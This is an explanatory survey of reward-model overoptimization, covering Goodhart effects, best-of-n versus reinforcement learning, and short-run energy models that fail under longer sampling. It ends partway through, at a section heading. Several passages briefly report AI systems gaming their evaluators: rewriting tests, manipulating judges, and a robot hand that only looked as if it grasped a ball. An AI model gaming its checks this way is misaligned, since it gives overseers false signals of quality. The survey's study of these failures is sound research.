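# Learned evaluators trained against weak optimizers and then deployed against strong ones

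## Evaluators, optimizers and the strength of a search

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers of language models rely on evaluators because many qualities they want, such as helpfulness or good style, have no formula, and people are too slow and expensive to grade millions of responses. Developers collect a limited number of judgments, fit a model to them, and use that model to grade the remaining responses. An optimizer then looks for outputs with a high score. It may only draw a handful of responses and keep the one with the highest score, or it may retrain the whole language model to produce outputs that score higher.

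The evaluator's training data came from a search or sampling process, usually a mild one. A much stronger optimizer finds outputs unlike anything in that data, and the evaluator may rate some of them highly by mistake. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the outputs falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

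### Reward models, judges and verifiers

The commonest evaluator is the reward model. Annotators, or sometimes a language model in their place, read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each response a single number, r. A formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two numbers into the probability that response A wins:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

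Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss step by step, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes it as the standard recipe.

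The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The loss also covers only the pairs in a fixed dataset, so the score for a response unlike any in those pairs is an extrapolation.

A judge is a language model that receives instructions, a question and usually two answers, and writes out a verdict. It can work without special training, from a prompt that asks for an impartial comparison and warns against favouring the longer answer or the first one. Developers also train models specifically as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges to give the verdict at once and others to reason in writing first. They showed each pair of stories to the judge in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

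A verifier predicts whether an answer is correct, whereas a reward model predicts whether people would prefer it. Developers train verifiers on single solutions labeled right or wrong, so they don't need pairs of answers. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that the final answer is right, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Developers also check answers with ordinary programs that involve no learning, such as unit tests for code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups these programmatic checks with human and AI feedback, describing each as a function that stands in imperfectly for what the developers want. A test suite, for example, checks the result but does not check how the model reached it.

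### From best-of-n to gradient search

Any of these scores can be optimized. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the policy (the model whose outputs are scored) and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Beam search can apply the evaluator before the response is complete. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), for example, the policy writes N candidate first steps of a solution, a process reward model scores them, and the algorithm keeps the best N/M. It then samples M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and repeats the cycle for up to 40 rounds. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant that relies less on the evaluator. It ranks unfinished responses by the policy's own probabilities and applies the reward model only to the few that are completed.

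Pruning partial solutions lets a search find solutions that best-of-n would almost never draw. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. Only about one draw in a million will be correct throughout, but a beam search with a good step-by-step evaluator needs only a few samples per step. For the same reason, beam search is also much better at finding 20-step solutions that are wrong but get high scores from the evaluator. In the 2024 experiments, on competition problems in high-school mathematics, beam search beat best-of-n with small budgets but often fell behind with larger ones, up to 256 samples. On the easier problems its accuracy dropped as the budget grew. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

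Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates a batch of responses, the evaluator scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the high-scoring ones more probable. The next batch comes from the adjusted policy, and training may run for thousands of batches. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the scores to discourage the policy from drifting from its starting point.

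Gradient-based search over the input doesn't need a policy. The algorithm uses the evaluator's weights to estimate which change of token (a word or piece of a word) would raise the score most, makes a change, and repeats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran 1,000 rounds of such a search against an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha. The highest-scoring text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model they used as the starting policy. Ordinary sampling from that model would produce the text about once in 10^580 draws.

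### Three senses of "stronger"

The usual order, with best-of-n as the weak optimizer and gradient search as the strong one, is convenient but runs three different things together.

An optimizer can be stronger because it searches through more candidates. Best-of-60,000 is stronger than best-of-16 only in this way, since both draw each candidate independently from the same starting policy.

A search can also be stronger because it takes more successive steps, each building on the last. Beam search takes these steps within one response, and reinforcement learning takes them throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes best-of-n as a very local search around the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy produced by the previous step.

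Finally, an optimizer can use more information about the evaluator. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning use only the evaluator's score, while gradient search uses its weights. A capable policy may have another kind of information, because it can reason about how its answers will be graded. Wang and colleagues think this is what distinguishes reward hacking in current models from the older examples in classical reinforcement learning.

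An evaluator that withstands one kind of strong search may fail against another. Sixty thousand independent draws severely test how it handles a large number of candidates, but they reveal little about how it handles a search that takes a thousand small steps in a direction no single draw would have taken.

### Measuring the distance

To express how far an optimizer has moved the outputs, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler). For an optimized distribution P and a starting distribution Q over responses y, it is

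KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the policy has not changed.

Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher than a given response. For a random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws it has the density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is

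KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treated it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat one, as with long texts. The paper's expression for the probability of each output also implies that best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was before.

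Comparing different optimizers by their KL divergence is risky. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, and they point out that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the score. In an extreme case, a policy that used the best text from Kwa and colleagues' gradient search once in a hundred responses, and otherwise behaved as before, would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy. That is more than best-of-n reaches with a million samples, yet the policy's average score would barely change.

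### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the outputs at every stage, and asking people each time costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a small model's score, called the proxy score, and tracked the gold score throughout. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score first rose and then fell, and they fitted a separate curve to this pattern for each optimizer.

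One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Here the gold score reveals the proxy's error, as intended. But with n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55.

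Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their set-up, which captures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Annotators can prefer a response that only appears to do what they asked. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold model and the proxies are also all built on the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice.

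Researchers still use gold models. Raychev and colleagues trained one with 32 billion parameters to judge creative writing, using Reddit votes as labels. It agreed with those labels on 79 percent of pairs it had not seen. Those pairs were stories written by people, but the model was then used to rate stories from policies that were still being optimized. A gold model used this way is itself a learned evaluator operating outside its training data, so results that depend on it are about that model's ratings, not the judgments of readers in general.

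### Four Goodhart effects, and what noise can do

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy can come apart from the goal.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players, and not the best ones.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.
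- Causal: proxy and goal go together because of some common cause, and acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, games the measure. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them.

Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that their results might not hold once such behaviour appeared. Four years later, a survey by Wang and colleagues lists rewriting tests and manipulating judges among the known forms of reward hacking.

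Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable, since no proxy is perfect, and it is tempting to blame it for everything. A short calculation shows why it cannot carry that weight. Let the proxy score be the gold score X plus an independent error Z, both with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. Among responses with a proxy score of c, the expected gold score is

E(X | X + Z = c) = E(X) + (c − E(X) − E(Z)) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

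The fraction at the end is the covariance of gold and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Independent error increases the variance but not the covariance, so the fraction shrinks as the error grows but stays above zero. If the gold score and the error each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, best-of-16 yields an average proxy score of about 2.5 and an average gold score of about 1.2. Best-of-1,000 yields about 4.6 and 2.3, and best-of-60,000 yields about 6.0 and 3.0. Half of the gain in proxy score is error at every stage, but more search always raises the average gold score.

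The Gaussian assumption matters. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, the quality of the top-scoring responses eventually falls back to the starting policy's average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the difference between useless and harmful over-optimization to the tail of the error. But Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the scores of two open reward models. Independent error of any shape also cannot push best-of-n below the quality of a random draw, because with the same error distribution a better response is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one.

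A falling gold score must therefore have another cause. Either the error has heavy tails, or it depends on the response and grows where the search leads. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their own experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart, and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found also support this explanation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

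### One distribution for training, another in use

Theorists often state an evaluator's accuracy as an average over the starting policy's outputs. For example, He and colleagues assume that the mean squared error under that policy is at most ε². This assumption also limits the error under a weak search. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on its outputs is at most n·ε². With scores between 0 and 1 and ε² = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 for n = 16. At n = 100 it reaches 1, which is the largest error possible, so it no longer rules anything out. A response that the starting policy gives once in a million draws can have a completely wrong score and add only a millionth to the average. For this reason, He and colleagues need a separate assumption about the evaluator's error on the best response.

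The outputs an evaluator scores can also change without a strong search. In the 2024 experiments on mathematics, the researchers first trained a verifier on a public set of human labels for solutions by GPT-4. When the solutions came from PaLM 2 instead, the verifier was easy to exploit even with best-of-n, and the researchers suspected the change of model was the cause. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well an evaluator will work when the outputs change. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold labels on fixed pairs more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained the better policy, as rated by the gold judge.

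In each of these cases, developers trained the evaluator on one distribution of outputs, but the deployed optimizer produced another. The question is how much of its accuracy the evaluator keeps on the second distribution, and whether anyone can tell before running the search.

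## Energy models trained with short sampling runs fail under long ones

Image generation is an unusually clear case of an evaluator that works under a weak search and fails under a strong one. An energy model is a network that gives every possible image a number, called its energy. A low energy means that the image is probable, so minus the energy serves as a score. The optimizer is a sampler that starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step towards higher scores. The strength of the search is the number of steps, so researchers can train a model with 100 steps, run the same sampler for longer, and look at the pictures.

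### Training on the model's own samples

Let f(x) be the score of an image x, that is, minus its energy. The model gives x the probability

p(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(f) over all possible images. Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many images. Maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the weights θ to make the training images as probable as possible, gets around this. The logarithm of an image's probability is f(x) − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to θ turns out to be the average of ∂f/∂θ over images sampled from the model itself. Each update therefore follows a difference of two averages:

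(average of ∂f/∂θ over training images) − (average of ∂f/∂θ over the model's samples)

Researchers call the training images positive samples and the images the model generates negative samples. Each update raises the scores of the positive samples and lowers those of the negative samples. Once the two averages are equal, training stops changing the model.

The expensive part is producing the negative samples. The usual method for images is Langevin sampling, which repeats the step

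x_new = x + (ε²/2) · ∇f(x) + ε · z

Here ∇f(x) is the change in the pixels that raises the score fastest, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and ε sets the size of both. The gradient moves the image towards higher scores, while the noise keeps the sampler from settling on the highest-scoring image. If ε is small and the chain of steps is long enough, the images follow p(x), a steady state that depends only on the energy and not on the starting point.

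A chain may need an enormous number of steps to reach its steady state, because it tends to get stuck near one kind of image. Every update of the weights also needs new negative samples, so researchers have long used shortcuts. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training image. Persistent chains start where the chains of an earlier update stopped. Both methods are meant to start chains near the steady state, so that a few steps are enough. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) still describes very short chains as a successful way to save computation.

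### A fixed run from noise

Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, started every chain from uniform noise instead of trying to start near the steady state. They ran each chain for a fixed number of steps K, usually 100, and updated the weights as if the results were fair samples from the model. They call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and admit that the scheme looks hopeless.

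The 100-step sampler still produced good images. The standard measure, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of an image classifier's activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the sampler scored 23.0, against 32.7 for DCGAN, an early generative adversarial network, and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder.

In a companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2020), Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues trained a model of flower photographs using 100-step sampling runs that started from noise, then let the sampler run past 100 steps. The flowers turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy than any real photograph, so the model gives its best scores to pictures that look nothing like its training data.

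Nijkamp and colleagues found the same defect in all the earlier models they examined, regardless of the network structure or where the chains had started. One example was the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, a network that learns to separate real images from generated ones. Its developers did not intend it as a probability model, and Nijkamp and colleagues include it only for reference, but it is the closest of their examples to a verifier. Earlier researchers had missed the problem because they presented short-run samples as if they came from the steady state. *EBM Life Cycle* (2022) reports the same outcome for normalizing flows, score-based models and diffusion models, so the problem also affects networks that were not trained as energy models.

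### What training constrains and what it leaves free

Why the short run succeeds is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the image, f(x) = θ·h(x). Then ∂f/∂θ is just h(x), and training comes to rest when

average of h over K-step samples = average of h over training images

Statisticians call this moment matching. True maximum likelihood requires the same equation to hold at the steady state, while short-run training requires it only for the distribution after K steps. For a general network, the features change with the weights, but the equation has the same form.

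In the fixed-feature case, Nijkamp and colleagues also prove an exact identity. Let q be the short-run distribution, p_short the steady state of the energy that produced it, and p_ML the model that true maximum likelihood would have found. Then

KL(q‖p_short) = KL(q‖p_ML) + KL(p_ML‖p_short)

If the short-run samples are good, the first term on the right is small, so nearly all of the gap between the samples and the steady state is error in the steady state.

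For this reason they keep the sampler and discard the energy, which is the part that anyone who wants an evaluator needs. They treat the 100 steps as a single generator that turns noise into an image, and use the energy only to steer those steps towards a target that the chain never reaches. Because the chain doesn't converge, each image still depends on the noise it started from, so they can blend two starting points to get a smooth series of faces, or search for the noise that reproduces a given photograph. A converged chain would allow neither, because its output no longer depends on its starting point. They don't recommend giving up on valid energy models, and the companion paper also aims to train one.

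### An illustration in one dimension

A toy example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose an "image" is a single number x between −20 and 20, and the training data have a mean of 10. The score is f(x) = θx, where θ is the model's only weight. Since ∂f/∂θ = x, the gradient for each update is the data mean minus the mean of the negative samples. Each sampling chain starts at x = 0 and adds 0.01θ to x at every step, without noise.

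After 100 steps, a chain is at 100 × 0.01θ = θ. When θ is 0, the negative samples are 10 short of the data, so the update raises θ. θ keeps rising until it reaches 10, when the 100-step chains end exactly at the data and the update vanishes. Nothing measured during training would suggest a fault, but after 200 steps the same chain reaches 20, the edge of the range, and stays there.

True maximum likelihood gives a weight of about 0.09, because a density proportional to exp(θx) on this range has the mean 20·coth(20θ) − 1/θ, which equals 10 at that θ. The model then makes x = 20 about 2.5 times as probable as x = 10. The short-run score, with θ = 10, slopes in the right direction but is more than 100 times too steep. It makes the ratio e^100, or about 10^43, and gives the steady state a mean of 19.9.

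Short-run training cannot find the correct weight. With θ = 0.09, a chain would move only 0.09 in 100 steps, so the negative samples would fall far short of the data and the next update would raise θ again. To reach the steady state from 0, the chain would need noise matched to the step size (ε²/2 = 0.01) and about 12,000 steps.

Lengthening the sampling runs used in training only delays the failure if nothing else changes. Training with 1,000 steps gives θ = 1, and the chain then reaches the edge after 2,000 steps, again twice its training length. A more flexible score could decrease beyond 10, but no negative samples reach that region during training, so no update would make it decrease.

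Real networks also learn steeper energy functions when trained with fewer sampling steps. In the 2020 paper, Nijkamp and colleagues found that, when sampling adds little noise, the average step length times the number of steps roughly equals the average distance from a noise image to a training image. The chains run in nearly straight lines, and training with more steps makes each step shorter.

Figures from the 2019 paper fit this well. Nijkamp and colleagues trained versions of one small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with different values of K. The average size of the gradient was 7.78 with 5 steps, 1.76 with 25 and 0.49 with 100. Multiplying each by its number of steps gives 39, 44 and 49, so a twentyfold increase in K raised the product by only about a quarter. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added more noise to the training images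 for the shorter runs to keep training stable.

### Balanced energies without convergence

The defect does not show up in the training signal. Nijkamp and colleagues describe each update by two properties. The first is the average energy of the positive samples minus that of the negative samples. If the positive samples have lower energy, the update widens the gap (expansion). If the negative samples have lower energy, the update narrows it (contraction). The second property is whether the chains have converged to the steady state.

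Healthy training alternates between expansion and contraction. An expansion steepens the score, so the next chains climb further and a contraction follows. The energy difference settles around zero after only a few updates, and it governs both the stability of training and the quality of short-run images. It would be zero for a perfect model with a perfect sampler, but it also settles around zero when the chains never come near the steady state, so a developer who watches only this number cannot tell the two cases apart. The realism of long-run images depends on convergence.

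The first step in fixing this is to run the sampler with enough noise. The researchers had switched the noise off in their 100-step image experiments, which reduced the sampler to gradient ascent on the score. Training could then make the gradient as steep as the 100-step budget required. With enough noise, the gradient has to balance the noise instead. The researchers recommend setting ε close to the spread of the data along its narrowest direction, which was about 0.015 for 32-by-32-pixel images with values between −1 and 1.

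The chains must also come close to the steady state during training. This took about 20,000 steps per update when the chains started from noise, but only 500 with persistent chains, which continue from saved images. The researchers kept a bank of 10,000 images and advanced 100 of them at each update. They also had to replace Adam, the usual training algorithm, with plain stochastic gradient descent. To their knowledge, the resulting network was the first of its kind to produce realistic long-run samples.

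Persistent chains do not help without the noise. With a small ε, images that start near the data easily reach energies lower than the data's, contraction dominates, and the score flattens towards a constant. The researchers also count a long chain as an approximate steady-state sample even if it never moves from one kind of image to another. Their result therefore supports the learned energy near realistic images, but is weaker evidence that the model gives different kinds of image the right proportions.

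Other training methods can also produce a sound steady state. *MCMC* (2025), a survey of sampling methods, cites diffusion recovery likelihood (2021), which keeps long-run samples from the model's conditional distributions realistic.

### The number of steps becomes part of the model

The effect also appears in much simpler energy models, where researchers can measure convergence directly. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer, with connections only between the layers. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained these machines with 10 to 10,000 sampling steps per update, starting each run from a random state. They then sampled from the trained machines for up to 100,000 steps and tracked several measures of quality.

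When k was too small for convergence, sample quality peaked at almost exactly k steps and then declined. The researchers say the machines "memorize" the length of the sampling runs used in training. They saw the same behaviour on all nine of their datasets, which included handwritten digits, faces and human genomes. A machine trained on digits with 10 steps produced all ten digits in fair proportion after 10 steps. After much longer runs, its samples still looked like digits but were less varied, with too many 1s.

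Their likelihood curves closely resemble the proxy and gold curves of reward-model experiments. The model's log-likelihood for its own samples rose during sampling, reached its value for the real data at about k steps, and kept rising as the independent measures of quality got worse. Decelle and colleagues conclude that samples scoring well above the real data are a sign of poor learning.

They also found that the number of steps needed for convergence grows during training. Ten steps stopped being enough after about 1,000 updates, 500 steps after about 10,000, and 10,000 steps after about 100,000. A run length that is long enough early in training can therefore become too short later. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) reports a related effect with a persistent chain. In a small machine where the fit to the data could be calculated exactly, sampling too slowly relative to the weight updates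 made the dominant weights too large and worsened the model late in training. This is a reason to stop training early.

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, proved why quality peaks at the training length. For a standard sampler, the distribution after k steps can be written as

p_k = steady state + Σ c_i · exp(−k·|λ_i|) · u_i

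The terms in the sum are left over from the chain's starting point, which determines their coefficients c_i, and each term shrinks at its own rate |λ_i| as the chain runs. Short-run training fits the sum of the steady state and these terms to the data. If the chain runs longer, the terms shrink but the steady state doesn't change, so the samples no longer match the data.

Under their theorem, a model whose parameters have stopped changing in training reproduces the averages of the training data only if the sampler uses the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps as in training. In the one-dimensional illustration, a chain that starts at −5 instead of 0 ends at 5 after 100 steps, and one with steps twice as long ends at 20. The theorem applies only to the averages that appear in the training equation. Other properties of the samples may be better or worse than if the sampler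 had converged during training.

For Gaussian data, the error can be calculated from the theory. A chain that starts at 0 and runs for a time k has variance (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J, where J is the learned weight, and its steady-state variance is 1/J. If the data have variance 1, training with k = 1 gives J ≈ 0.80 and a steady-state variance of about 1.25, while training with k = 0.6 gives a steady-state variance of about 3.2. When k is 0.5 or less, no positive J fits the data and training diverges.

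Agoritsas and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained with 150 sampling steps, and its samples had the best FID at 150 steps. In another experiment, they trained Boltzmann machines on data from a known physical model so they could compare the learned weights with the true ones. Training with one step produced samples as good as training with 50 steps, but the weights were very poor. With two or more steps, the weights still captured useful information about the data. Good samples from a weak sampler are therefore little evidence that the energy is correct, although an energy trained with short runs may still be useful.

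A correct energy can also give poor samples when the run is short. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, a and b, that should be equally likely. The sampler starts at a and proposes a move to b with probability 3/4. The correct energy is the same for both states, so the sampler accepts every proposal, and a single step takes it to b three times out of four. If b instead has an energy log(3/2) higher than a's, the sampler accepts only two proposals in three, and a one-step run ends in each state equally often. But at steady state, this energy gives b a probability of only 2/5.

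Banerjee and colleagues then took twelve small random systems whose true energy they knew, and trained a separate energy for each run length. For runs of 4, 8 and 16 steps, the trained energies gave more accurate samples than the true energy in all 36 cases, judged by the median over repeated trainings. For six of the systems, they also report which multiplier on the true energy gave the best results. The median was 9.04 for 4 steps, 2.00 for 8 and 1.22 for 16. Anyone who chose between energies by the output of a short run would prefer the exaggerated energy, even though it is the worse evaluator.

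In the largest recent test, the failure was milder. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, trained an energy model with 609 million parameters on ImageNet, using 40 sampling steps. The FID was best at 60 steps (3.82) and then worsened, while the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier recognizes with confidence, kept rising up to 120 steps. The images became sharper and more typical of their class, but less varied. Lee and colleagues present the number of steps as a useful control, with longer runs for sharpness and shorter ones for variety.

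The peak at 60 steps instead of 40 may not contradict the theorem, because many of the training chains started from stored results of earlier chains and so had in effect run for more than 40 steps. The training also included a term that rewards the sampler for reaching varied images with low energy, to reduce the bias that short chains cause. This term may partly explain why the images did not degrade severely. The test was also mild, since 120 steps is only three times the training length.

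The same model gives some idea of how well a short-run energy evaluates images that no optimizer chose. Lee and colleagues used the energy to separate ImageNet photographs from four other collections. Its average score was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for the best of three diffusion-type models. Its scores ranged from 0.90 on photographs of plants and animals to 0.64 on two collections of scenes.

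### The likeness to reward models and its limits

A reward model is mathematically similar to an energy model. When reinforcement learning maximizes the reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). This is the steady-state distribution of an energy model. A real training run stops before reaching it, so, as with the 100-step sampler, good outputs at the stopping point are weak evidence about the outputs that further training would produce.

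An energy model's negative samples come from a search for samples that it currently scores highly, and each update lowers the scores of the samples just found. Developers instead fit a reward model to labels on a fixed set of responses, without an optimizer searching for responses that the model scores highly.

Because of this difference, reward models have no direct counterpart to the excess steepness of short-run energies. θ rose to 10 in the one-dimensional illustration because the chains had only 100 steps. In Bradley-Terry training, how often annotators prefer one response to another determines the correct difference in score, regardless of how many samples are drawn later. The theory of short-run training therefore gives no reason to expect a reward model to work best at a particular n or after a particular number of reinforcement-learning steps.

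A short-run energy model is trained against one search procedure, and it gives good results when that procedure is repeated. An ordinary reward model is trained without any search against it, so even a weak search may reach responses that it scores wrongly.

Energy models and reward models also differ in what counts as success. Samples from an energy model should match the training data, so sampling has a natural place to stop, and any overshoot is an error. Even a correct energy may give its highest score to an untypical image, so the fair test is a long run with the right amount of noise rather than a search for the maximum. Users of a reward model want responses better than those in its training data, so they can't decide when to stop by checking whether the responses match that data.

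Other learned evaluators resemble energy models more closely when their training loop includes a search, as when developers retrain a reward model on fresh samples from the policy or train a classifier on adversarial inputs. This search usually has a fixed budget too.

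## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

The theory of short-run training predicts how much optimization gives the best outputs with an energy model, but not with a reward model. For reward models, researchers have to measure that amount, and it depends on the optimizer. Later work builds on the measurements Gao and colleagues made in 2022, when they ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward models.

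### Two fitted curves

The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers trained the proxies on labels from the 6-billion-parameter gold model. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, but left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

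Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The average gold score then followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Each optimizer has its own α, which governs how fast the gold score rises at first, and its own β, which governs how soon the score starts to fall. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

The best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so scores should rise roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that no optimizer can do better than this if gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the starting policy chooses without regard to quality. Under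 these assumptions, a policy within K nats of the starting policy gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the bracket is the gain per unit of d, and under overoptimization it shrinks as d grows.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β − β·log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

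| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Back to zero at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(A caption in the 2022 paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Some invented coefficients show how different the curves can be. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gain of 0.6, which takes about 147 samples. The gain falls to 0.4 at 60,000 samples and would reach zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, reinforcement learning peaks at about 55 nats with a gain of 0.74, and falls back to zero only at about 403 nats. At 4 nats, where best-of-n peaks, its gain is only 0.46, and it needs about 11 nats to reach 0.6.

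The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is more tentative. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only one of the two scores that a developer normally sees.

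### Why reinforcement learning moves further

Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, since doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence from it. In reinforcement learning, the changes multiply because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. A response whose probability rises by 10 percent at each of 1,000 updates ends up about 10^41 times as likely as at the start, whereas best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely.

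In the 2022 experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance a policy has moved, so a policy that keeps moving in much the same direction should produce quadratic growth. If successive updates went in unrelated directions, the divergence would grow only in proportion to their number.

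A KL divergence of ten nats after best-of-n is not comparable to one of ten nats after PPO, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour at a low KL divergence. Gao and colleagues still find KL divergence useful for tracking a single optimizer.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests the proxy score as another measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, since both raise it directly. The two gold-score curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaks higher than that of best-of-n. So although reinforcement learning can take a policy much further from its starting point, a developer who stopped PPO training at the right moment would have got responses with a higher gold score than best-of-n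 could produce with any number of samples.

### The KL penalty and the size of the policy

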